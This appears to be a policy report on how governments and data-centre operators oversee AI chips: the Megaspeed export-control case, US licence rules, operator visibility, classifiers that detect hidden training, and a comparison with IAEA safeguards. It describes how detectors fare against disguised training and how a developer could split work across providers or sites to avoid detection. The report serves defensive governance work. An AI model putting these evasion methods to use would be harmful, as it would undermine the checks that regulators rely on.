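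Mida has some information about who rents space in Malaysia's data centres. Press reports counted three of the seven companies as Malaysian. Tan reported that the ministry corrected this to two because Mida's records showed that PT Megaspeed International, Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, was neither a Malaysian company nor an operator or tenant in Malaysia. A foreign agency could have used this small piece of local knowledge before publishing its list.

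Malaysia's public position became firmer over November. On the 13th, the ministry said that it does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally, though it expects companies to take them into account. Five days later, CNA published *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026) reports that by the end of the month the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Nvidia had to be more open about which companies buy its chips if Malaysia was to enforce its rules effectively. Malaysia had about 55 working data centres, out of 117 in all, and officials could use Nvidia's sales records to decide where to look first.

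### Singapore and the Megaspeed case

The investigation of Megaspeed is the best-documented attempt so far by a rule-maker and a host state to police the same AI company. In 2024, the US Department of Commerce began investigating possible export control violations after it noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for the diversion of sensitive chips, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

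Singapore had meanwhile started its own investigation, which its Ministry of Home Affairs describes in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, on suspicion of false declarations in the purchase of servers. On 24 June 2025, BIS officials carried out a check at Megaspeed with its then chief executive, Alice Huang, present. The ministry says Singapore did not know of the American interest in the company until then. If so, the two governments had been investigating the same firm for about four months without the United States telling the host government.

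The governments also describe that visit differently. The American statement describes it first as an on-site end-use check that BIS agents conducted with Singaporean law enforcement, and later as an enforcement action. Singapore describes it as a "voluntary" post-shipment verification by BIS. Singapore's police interviewed Huang the same day for their own case. The word "voluntary" suggests that Megaspeed could have refused the visit.

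The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market, and the police wanted to know whether they had then moved elsewhere, contrary to the declarations. Records in Singapore could not settle that. The police particularly wanted information from Supermicro, the American company that supplied servers, but the ministry said its cooperation was limited. Singapore raised this with US authorities in July 2025 and has repeated the request several times since September 2025, with limited results. The American statement does not mention these requests. Asked whether Washington had helped enough, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming," as reported in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026).

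In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed offences relating to the declarations. They found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, and they issued her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. The US criminal investigation also continues. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

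BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List seventeen months after the visit. Publicity may have influenced the timing as much as anything the investigators found.

Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it offers to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips. The prime minister said the two sides are working out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". Singapore would give American officials access to carry out inspections themselves, rather than enforce the rules for them. This suits a government that wants to keep receiving American chips without acting on America's behalf in a dispute with China.

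Singapore does punish some of the same conduct under its ordinary criminal law. Between February 2025 and July 2026 it charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud by false representation in buying servers. A buyer who lies to a supplier about where the servers are going may commit fraud in Singapore whatever American law requires. However, the charge depends on a lie, so it cannot be used to enforce a rule against remote access when a company is open about renting its chips to a Chinese customer.

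The host also cannot see most of the trade. Tham (2026) reported in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales in 2025, but companies there used only 1% of the chips. The vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sold to Singapore never enter the country. Singaporean officials may have jurisdiction over the buyer and its paperwork while the machines are in another country, which is roughly what happened with Megaspeed.

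### Licences for five countries, and a warning

The rule that restricted remote access also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided it could no longer rely on the judgement of buyers and hosts in these countries, which it describes as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". US rules had formally required a licence for all countries since January 2025, but BIS enforced this only for certain groups of countries and for companies with parents in China or similar countries. Until November 2026, a Malaysian-owned company that served only Malaysian customers could buy as many chips as it liked. It now needs a licence regardless of who its customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list.

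Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from licensing if they meet reporting requirements. Microsoft can ship to its own data centre in Johor and report directly to BIS rather than going through a Malaysian official. A locally owned competitor has to wait for a licence, which gives American cloud companies an advantage. The security argument for the exemption is that BIS can punish an American company at home if it reports falsely.

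Public enforcement records show no obvious difference that would explain why the UAE lost most of its licence requirements in July while these countries gained new ones in November. Singapore has brought charges, allowed an American inspection and published a fairly frank account of its investigation. The UAE has closer military ties with the United States, a framework agreement and very large investments there, and it got eight American companies and two Emirati ones onto a list. BIS may have intelligence that justifies the different treatment, but other governments can see that the UAE's negotiated deal brought better terms than Singapore's record of prosecutions.

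The rule also contains a threat aimed at governments. The Commerce Department says it will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider consequences for them, such as:

- restrictions on the country's exports to the United States;
- new licence requirements for advanced chips;
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system;
- blacklisting, or temporary export bans, for the foreign companies and people involved.

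All but the last of these penalties would fall on a whole country, including companies that did nothing wrong. A government could also incur them without having broken a promise, since Singapore and Malaysia have both said they do not enforce American controls. The threat is meant to get host governments to make the effort that an agreement would otherwise have to secure, and Washington gives up very little by making it.

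The rule's summary gives no test for whether a government is tolerating evasion. A government that knows of a smuggling ring and does nothing surely is. The answer is less clear for one that has too few inspectors, or one whose law permits what American law forbids, as Malaysian law seems to do for renting chips to Chinese companies. This vagueness lets the department respond to cases it did not foresee, but it may also discourage hosts from looking for evasion. A country that investigates energetically will find more evasion than one that leaves its data centres alone, and will look worse if American officials judge by the number of scandals. To avoid this, BIS would have to give hosts credit for cases they find and report themselves.

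There are small signs that cooperation might earn Singapore an exemption from the US licence requirement. Ler (2026) reports in *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* that on 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said Washington wanted it to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". Two weeks earlier, the two governments had agreed to work on practical arrangements for trusted access to American technology. But the licence requirement remains, and a government deciding how much effort to put into cooperating will probably wait to see whether Singapore gets an exemption.

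Malaysia sent its advice to operators soon after the blacklisting, which is consistent with the view that the threat works. A simpler explanation is that Malaysia wanted to reassure investors, who were already nervous. The country has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA.

### Earlier attempts

American officials had tried other ways of using hosts. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the companies, which drew it up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. G42 made binding promises about security, who could use the technology and compliance with trade rules. Reuters reported that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke them. Both governments were therefore depending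 on Microsoft to police its business partner. Microsoft had the technical access to do this because G42 was to run its services on Microsoft's cloud. But Microsoft also had a $1.5 billion investment and a seat on G42's board to protect. The full agreement is not public.

In the autumn of 2024 BIS created a more general scheme by extending its *validated end-user* programme to data centres. Since 2007 the programme has let approved foreign buyers receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. An operator seeking approval for a data centre had to describe its owners, customers, building and network security, agree to on-site reviews by US officials, and report regularly afterwards. BIS said that it might also seek assurances from the host government about the safety and security of the technology. These would have supplemented the operator's promises, which were the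 main ones. BIS does not appear to have approved any data centre before its next plan replaced this one, so there is little evidence from the scheme on whether the assurances would have helped.

That next plan was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips with few restrictions, while countries under arms embargoes could have bought almost none. Everyone else, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and all five countries in the November 2026 rule, would have been in the middle group, with a default limit of 790 million TPP per country through 2027. That is about 49,900 H200s, at 15,832 TPP each. Companies that met strict security standards could have brought in more through the validated end-user programme.

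The White House said that, under the rule, a government in the middle group could double its country's chip limit by signing an agreement to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States. This would have allowed the country roughly another 50,000 chips. Governments would have known in advance what they would gain by signing, and would not have needed a presidential visit to get it. However, the same limit would have applied to a country with one small data centre and a country planning gigawatts of capacity, and the limits would have constrained friendly governments with no record of diversion.

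Compliance with the AI Diffusion Rule was due to begin on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and it never enforced it. The administration instead negotiated with countries individually, as in the Gulf, where security promises could be traded for investment as well as chips. Separate deals can be quicker and suit each host better, but they make it difficult for anyone outside the talks to judge what a promise was worth or whether the host has kept it.

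### A foreign law on the host's soil

Saudi Arabia has proposed reversing the usual arrangement, so that a foreign country's law would apply inside certain data centres in the kingdom. Its telecommunications regulator published the proposal, a draft Global AI Hub Law, in April 2025. The draft extends the idea of the *data embassy*, a facility where a state stores data on another state's territory but under its own law. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement, to keep copies of its most important government records in case of a cyberattack or invasion. Luxembourg owns the building, but its officials cannot enter Estonia's part without permission.

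The Saudi draft describes three versions. In a *private hub*, a foreign government would run a data centre for its own use. In an *extended hub*, a company would run the centre and serve its customers under the guest country's law. Both would need an agreement between the two governments. In a *virtual hub*, a Saudi provider would store customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government had designated. That state's courts could issue orders about the data, and Saudi authorities would help carry them out.

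A rule-maker that became a guest country could apply its own rules and would not need the host to judge whether someone had broken them. This could be an advantage for safety rules, which need inspectors with access to the developer. American or European inspectors could in principle work in Riyadh under a law they know. They would still depend on Saudi police to force entry, on the Saudi grid for power, and on the Saudi government not to end the agreement.

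Other guests could get the same protection. If China agreed a hub with Saudi Arabia, Saudi officials might give up the right to inspect it, and then couldn't check it for the United States even if they wanted to. American export rules would still apply to any American chips in the building, but only the Chinese government could then let inspectors in, so BIS would have to decide everything at the licence stage.

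## What can a data centre operator see, and what can it stop?

A host government that wants to know what a customer is doing with a data centre's chips usually has to ask the company that hosts them. How much the company can tell the government depends on what the company rents out. A landlord knows how much electricity a tenant's hall draws, and a cloud company may also know how busy each chip is, but neither normally reads the customer's code.

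### Four roles and a customer check

Heim and colleagues assessed how well providers could fill each of the four roles with 2024 technology. As *securers*, good providers could keep out most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. As *record keepers*, they already stored most of what a regulator would want. As *verifiers*, they could probably establish who a customer was and the type and amount of its work, but not check its code or data. As *enforcers*, they could close a customer's account, which they do routinely, but could not block a particular model without seeing what the customer was running.

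The most developed plan for the verifier's role came a year earlier. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed adapting the checks that banks make. An operator would collect a customer's proof of incorporation and the names of its directors, identify its *beneficial owners* (anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it), and compare all this with government registries. The customer would say in general terms what it wanted the chips for, and the operator would watch for use that didn't fit. The operator would also report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs might include unclear funding, connections from a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than the leading models need.

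These checks would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at about the number of operations used to train GPT-4. They preferred to measure total operations because data centre operators already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations.

Parts of the plan have become law in a different form. The US rule of November 2026 requires operators to investigate their customers' ownership, but it measures the capacity a customer can use at one time rather than the total operations it has used. It also restricts more customers. Egan and Heim advised against a blanket ban on Chinese customers and would have required licences only for companies on the Entity List, whereas the rule requires one for any company that has a Chinese parent and rents capacity above the threshold. The United States proposed but never adopted the regular reports to the government,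 which would have given officials early warning of unusually large projects. European law covers much of the securer's role.

Egan and Heim also write that American regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, both reports and customers' efforts to avoid being reported rose sharply.

### What each kind of operator can see

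In *leased space*, the tenant brings its own machines. In *bare-metal rental*, the operator owns the machines but the customer controls all the software on them. In a *managed cloud*, the operator also runs the software that shares machines among customers. The table describes all three services using Heim and colleagues' survey of what providers collect. The survey covered companies that rent out machines, so the entries for leased space are inferred from who owns and controls the equipment.

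| Signal | Leased space | Bare-metal rental | Managed cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Has the tenant's, but not that of the tenant's customers | Has the customer's | Has the customer's, plus log-in addresses and devices |
| Payment | Has the rent payments | Has it | Has it |
| Chip-hours | Could estimate them from power use or an inspection | Has them, from billing | Has them, from billing |
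| Power draw | Has it for the hall, often for each rack | Has it for each machine | Has it for each machine, often for each chip |
| Network traffic | Could measure the volume in and out if it supplies the connection | Could also measure traffic between machines | Usually has both |
| Chip and memory activity | Cannot see it | Could collect it, but mostly through software the customer controls | Could collect it, and some companies do |
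| Code, data and models | Cannot see them | Cannot normally see them | Contracts forbid looking; confidential computing can make it technically impossible |

An operator's most reliable information is how much computing each customer uses. Heim and colleagues note that customers can falsify much of what they say about themselves, but would find it very hard or impossible to alter billing records of machines and hours. An operator may therefore know exactly how many chips a customer used but be wrong about the customer's identity.

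Encryption does not stop a data centre operator from estimating how much work a customer is doing. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, describes the protections that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer. All three encrypt stored data, and customers can arrange to hold the keys themselves so that the cloud company cannot read it. *Confidential computing* extends this protection to data in use, by processing it in a sealed part of the hardware that the operator can't look into. Together these can hide the code, the training data and the model, but not the bill, the electricity use, or the volume and timing of network traffic, which are what the operator needs for the estimate.

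### What chip-hours show

Suppose a customer rents 758 H200 chips, just enough to exceed the threshold in the November rule, for 90 days. The operator will bill 758 × 90 × 24, or about 1.64 million chip-hours. At 16-bit precision, an H200 can perform about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Real training jobs leave chips waiting for data and for each other much of the time, so 40% is a reasonable guess at utilisation. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, which gives:

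758 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × (7.776 × 10⁶) × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is roughly a quarter of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. At the same pace, the customer would take almost 13 months to reach the threshold.

But an operator that needs certainty cannot assume 40% utilisation. If every chip ran without pause at 8-bit precision, which some developers now use for much of their training, the same rental would yield 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the European threshold. From the bill alone, the operator can therefore work out only an upper limit, about five times the likely figure. To narrow the range, it has to measure how busy the chips were, which a managed cloud company can do but a landlord mostly can't.

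Even an exact total would not show what the operations were for. Training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a model) for each token, or fragment of text. Running a finished model, or *inference*, takes about two. For the same bill, a customer could use 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model of 100 billion parameters on about 3.9 trillion tokens, to train ten smaller models, or to process nearly 12 trillion tokens for the public with a finished model of 100 billion parameters.

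### Telling training from other work

Physical measurements can help to distinguish training from inference because training includes steps that inference lacks. After processing some text, the chips work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, then update the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the first pass. In a large training run, thousands of chips do this in step and exchange results about once a second, so the whole building's power use can pulse.

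In Heim and colleagues' review of earlier classifiers, the best-known result was 95% accuracy at recognising ten types of model on a university's computers. They thought even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, given what could follow from a false report to a regulator. Several experiments in 2026 did better.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, with up to eight chips working together. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. They also disguised training using knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. The new version caught between 43% and 87% of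 the disguised training when it had not seen that disguise before.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 3%, most of an operator's alarms can be false when nearly all jobs are ordinary. If an operator ran 10,000 ordinary jobs and 100 hidden training jobs, and these rates held for each job, it would catch 99 of the hidden jobs and wrongly flag 306 of the ordinary ones. About a quarter of its alarms would be correct. The operator could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more hidden training jobs.

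The readings are also only as trustworthy as the software that reports them. A managed cloud company controls that software, so it can use the method on its customers. But a bare-metal customer, or an operator that was itself under suspicion, could report false numbers unless the chip's hardware prevented it.

A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. They then tried four ways of disguising training. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training hidden by each of three disguises, even when its training data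 did not include that disguise. It detected 48–88% with the fourth, and an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach, also on one H200. The customer or operator first declares what the chip will do, the inspector records what that work looks like, and a monitor then flags anything different, so the inspector needs no examples of forbidden work. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate 758 separately monitored chips would produce about 86 false alarms an hour. If training was already going on while the inspector recorded the supposedly permitted work, the monitor could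 also miss later training without any sign of a fault.

A landlord has no access to individual chips, but it has a power meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training in a whole facility's electricity use. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight disguises worked, and in small tests it required roughly two to four times as much computing power to train an equally good model. With a full day of data, they still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. But all the power data were simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm also triggers the detector.

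Together, the experiments make it plausible that an operator could recognise a large training run if its owner was not trying hard to hide it. They don't show this for a working data centre, where thousands of chips serve many customers at once. Kimpson's test model had 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model. But hiding a run for months should be harder than hiding one for five seconds.

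*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that models now gain ability from extra computation after training, and that training and inference may come to look more alike. Developers also train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the successes, and much of that computation is inference, because the model is generating text. A rule that applied only to training could miss much of what makes a model more capable, however well the operator classified the work.

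### Customers with several providers

If a developer spreads a project across unrelated operators, at the same time or one after another, each operator could give a regulator accurate records that show nothing unusual. This resembles *structuring*, in which some customers divided large sums into smaller ones when American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000.

Heim and colleagues suggest that operators record the computing speed available to each customer as well as the total computation it has used. A customer that rents 20,000 chips for two weeks and then leaves may never reach a threshold based on total operations, but the speed would show that it could have been doing part of a much larger job. Recording speed doesn't help if the job is split into small parts across several operators. Somebody then has to compare the operators' records, and Egan and Heim warn that American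 antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing such information. They recommend that the government publish guidance on what is allowed. A regulator could collect the records itself, but it would have no automatic right to those of an operator in another country.

Smaller sites matter more as training across several locations improves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a government trying to hide a forbidden training run might spread it over sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors would have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They see promise in limiting how fast data can move between a group of chips and the outside world. Serving text to users requires little data transfer, whereas training across sites requires a great deal, so a limit could make such training impractical while still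 allowing operators to serve users. An operator could impose the limit without looking at any code, although customers with legitimate needs for fast connections would object.

### Whether a model is safe

An operator cannot tell from these signals whether a model is dangerous, because a model that readily helps with cyberattacks and one that refuses can produce the same bill and pattern of power use. Size is a rough guide to danger at best. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons in 2023 without needing much computing power. Their scheme would not have covered these models.

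Access to the customer's code and model would not solve this. Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of testing AI models is at an early stage, so many important properties may be impossible to verify even if everyone agrees that the tester has the right model and a secure place to test it. A data centre company would also be a poor choice for this work, since its staff are hired to run machines, not to study how models behave.

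### The privacy objection

Monitoring that tries to answer such questions also faces a constitutional objection in the United States. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government and does not normally restrict private companies. But Lu argues that a cloud company might count as the government's agent if it monitors customers only because the law requires it to. Customers who encrypt their data have a stronger claim to protection because they have taken deliberate steps to keep it private. American courts have often held that people give up this protection for information they share with a business. Lu thinks this may apply to records of computing use but not to encrypted content.

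Lu's second argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. If computer code is expression, ordering a company to write a tool for decrypting its customers' data forces it to say something it may disagree with. Lu thinks the government can probably require routine facts, such as how much computing power a customer used. It is more doubtful whether the government can require a company's subjective judgement, such as whether a model could be misused.

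The objection is weak against the November 2026 rule, which is mainly about ownership and capacity. It is much stronger against the January 2024 proposal, which would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers training models with potentially harmful capabilities. Lu's claim about decryption tools is the least settled part of the objection. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the court never ruled on the argument.

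These protections also do little for many of the customers the American rules are aimed at. In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to American agents' search of a foreigner's property abroad. A Chinese company renting chips in Johor would have to rely mainly on Malaysian law and its contract. It may also worry about more than one government. Heim and colleagues cite China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges companies to help the country's intelligence services, and American orders in 2022 that gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Customers who expect a monitoring system to end up being used for espionage will avoid operators that have one.

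The main reply to privacy concerns is to collect less data. Egan and Heim designed their scheme around chip-hours and the type of cluster so that operators would not need to see code or data. Rahman and Tajdari's readings also contain no customer content. Heim and colleagues would let an operator report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Confidential computing might let a customer prove one fact, such as having run a required test, without revealing anything else, although in 2024 developers had not yet fully validated this for everyday use.

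Physical measurements can still reveal confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used such signals to reconstruct the design of AI models, and have recovered users' text from traces of a model's internal routing. Their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one in 256 measurements, so an inspector could use a much slower sensor, which would probably reveal less of what the customer wants to protect.

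### What operators can stop

An operator can end a rental at any time. Short of that, it can refuse a request for more chips, reduce the number a customer already has, or stop one job and leave the others running. In a managed cloud, staff can carry out any of these within minutes by changing the customer's access. A bare-metal operator can switch off the machines or disconnect them from the network just as quickly. A landlord can cut the power to a hall, but this shuts down everything in it, and the lease may not allow it. Ending the lease is slower, as DayOne's 90 days for Speedmatrix suggest.

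Deciding to switch off a customer's machines usually takes longer than switching them off. Kimpson's monitor detected hidden training in about three seconds, but an operator then has to rule out a false alarm, ask the customer for an explanation and perhaps consult a lawyer or a regulator. A week's delay does limited damage when a training run lasts three months, but it is far too long when a model is breaking into other computers, and by then copies may be running elsewhere.

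Cutting off a training run does not undo it. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, in case a machine fails. A customer that has kept such copies outside the data centre can continue from the latest one with another operator, though the interruption may delay it by weeks or months.

Cutting off a customer by mistake can hurt people outside the dispute. If the customer was training a model, it loses the use of the chips and any work done since the last saved copy. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, suspending 758 chips for a day wastes about $55,000 of computing time. If the customer was running a finished model for a hospital or a bank, the service stops immediately for all its users. In the example with 306 false alarms and 99 correct ones, an operator that acted automatically on every alarm would wrongly stop about three jobs for each one it stopped correctly.

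Automatic monitoring is therefore better suited to starting an inquiry than to triggering a shutdown. Heim and colleagues recommend following up when a classifier is unsure, and limiting a suspicious job during the inquiry. They also want an appeals process, formal rules about when a developer may lose access, and an agreed channel between operators and regulators. Without those, an operator whose monitor raises an alarm has to weigh the risk of a lawsuit from its customer against the risk of a penalty from a foreign government, and it may know little more than that power use is rising and falling.

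## How do nuclear safeguards divide the work between the state and the inspectors?

A written agreement on who counts, who reports and who checks would help an operator with an ambiguous alarm. Nuclear plants have had one for half a century. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, runs *safeguards*, the accounting, inspection and monitoring it uses to verify that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The terms come from a model agreement, INFCIRC/153, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints.

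### The bargain

Under paragraph 7 of the model, the state must run a national system that accounts for and controls all its nuclear material under safeguards, and the IAEA verifies the system's findings, partly by taking its own measurements. Paragraph 31 requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's system and avoid repeating its work unnecessarily. This gives inspectors existing records to work from and reduces the number of foreign inspections in the state.

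| Task | Who does it | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the material and keep records | The plant's operator, within the state's system | 32, 51–58 |
| Report stocks and changes | The state | 59–69 |
| Compare reports with records and take independent measurements | IAEA inspectors | 7, 72, 74 |
| Work out how much material is unaccounted for, and how accurate that figure is | The IAEA | 30, 90 |

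The operator is not a party to the agreement. The state must ensure that operators keep records for at least five years and that their measurements meet international standards or their equivalent. The state must report any change in stocks within 30 days after the end of the month in which it occurred, and must report a suspected loss above an agreed limit without delay.

IAEA inspectors work under tight limits. A state can reject individual inspectors (paragraphs 9 and 85) and have its own officials accompany them (89). On routine inspections, they have access only to records and *strategic points*, the places in a plant where the two sides have agreed that measurements and cameras will be enough (76). Inspectors normally give a week's notice, or 24 hours at plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5% (83), though they may make some visits unannounced (84). They cannot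 operate the plant or give orders to its staff (87).

Inspection time is also capped. A reactor can receive at most a sixth of an inspector-year annually, which is 50 days' work for one person. For a plant handling plutonium, the maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days a year or 450, whichever is greater, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and its annual throughput in kilograms. A plant with 400 kg can therefore receive up to 30 × 20 = 600 days of inspection a year, and a plant with four times as much plutonium can receive only twice as many days.

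Within those ceilings, a state that keeps good accounts can receive lighter inspection. Paragraph 81 lists what the IAEA should consider, including how promptly the state reports, whether its figures agree with the inspectors', and how independent the operators are of the national accounting system. Saudi Arabia would do poorly on independence if it kept the chip accounts for state-owned Humain.

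This division of work lets a fairly small agency cover most of the world. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In the early 2020s its safeguards department had roughly 850 staff, fewer than 300 of them inspectors, and a regular budget of about €150 million a year. That is about €115,000 per site, including the cost of headquarters and laboratories. At the same rate, covering Malaysia's 55 working data centres would cost a little over €6 million a year. This estimate is crude, because nobody knows how often inspectors would have to visit a data centre, but the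 cost would be a tiny fraction of what investors have spent on the buildings.

Those figures leave out what governments and operators spend on keeping their own accounts. Under paragraph 15, each side pays for its own duties. The IAEA also supports the national systems with training courses and a capacity-building programme called COMPASS, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. A rule-maker that wanted host states to keep accounts of AI chips would probably have to provide similar support, since few trade ministries have audited a data centre.

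### How much, and how soon?

Paragraph 28 gives the aim of safeguards as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but the IAEA set the numbers for both terms separately. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A *timeliness goal* is the longest acceptable gap between a diversion and its detection, and roughly corresponds to the time needed to turn the material into part of a weapon.

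| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The IAEA can miss these goals if a state keeps inspectors away. In July 2025, after military attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium because a check of Iran's stock was overdue. In November, it reminded Iran that its agreement also required a report "without delay" on the attacked sites and the material there (IAEA, 2026).

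Nobody has agreed a significant quantity for chips. The American remote-access threshold, 758 H200s, is one candidate. The timeliness goal would depend on how many chips were missing. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would take about five months on 758 chips, so inspectors who counted every three months would be in time to interrupt it. If 20,000 chips disappeared and the work scaled perfectly, the same run would take six days. A single goal for diversions of every size, like those for nuclear material, would be too slow for the largest thefts or needlessly demanding for the smallest.

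### The material balance

Inspectors look for missing material with a calculation that any shopkeeper would recognise. They divide a plant into *material balance areas*, each small enough that the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. For a data centre, one building might be enough. The calculation is then:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

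Suppose a data centre starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 5,000 and sends out 800, mostly faulty ones returned to the manufacturer. At the end of the year, staff count 24,150.

20,000 + 5,000 − 800 − 24,150 = 50

According to the books, there should be 24,200 chips, so 50 are unaccounted for. Chips have serial numbers, so the operator can identify the 50 and look up where it last recorded them. They might be in a repair workshop, or a clerk might have entered a delivery twice. H200s usually come eight to a server, and 50 is not a multiple of eight, which would be a small hint that someone had removed individual chips or made a mistake, rather than taken whole servers.

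The calculation for plutonium almost never comes out at zero, even when nobody has taken any. A plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel handles it dissolved in acid. Staff estimate the quantity from the volume in a tank and the concentration in a sample, and both measurements are slightly off. Some plutonium also sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year with a standard error of 1%, the balance is uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors who accept a 5% false alarm rate can detect a diversion 95% of the time only if the missing amount is at least about 3.3 times the standard error, or 263 kg in this case.

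Plants can detect smaller losses by closing the balance more often. A month's throughput is 667 kg, so monthly closing cuts the standard error to 6.7 kg and the detectable loss to about 22 kg. This only works if the errors are random; a badly calibrated tank skews the measurements in the same direction every month. In 2003, Japan reported that it could not account for 206 kg of plutonium at its Tokai plant over 25 years, about 3% of the amount handled. It later cut the figure to 59 kg after re-estimating how much had gone into waste or decayed. Because accounting alone leaves so much doubt, paragraph 29 adds *containment and surveillance*, such as seals and cameras, which can show that nobody opened a store between two counts.

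Counting chips involves no such error, but someone still has to check that the operator's list is honest. Suppose the operator hid a loss by listing all 24,200 chips as present. If 758 were missing, inspectors who looked for about 95 serial numbers chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. If only 50 were missing, they would need to look for about 1,400. Inspectors would have to see the physical chips, because a dishonest operator could fake a list produced by its own software. That means opening servers, which takes them out of service.

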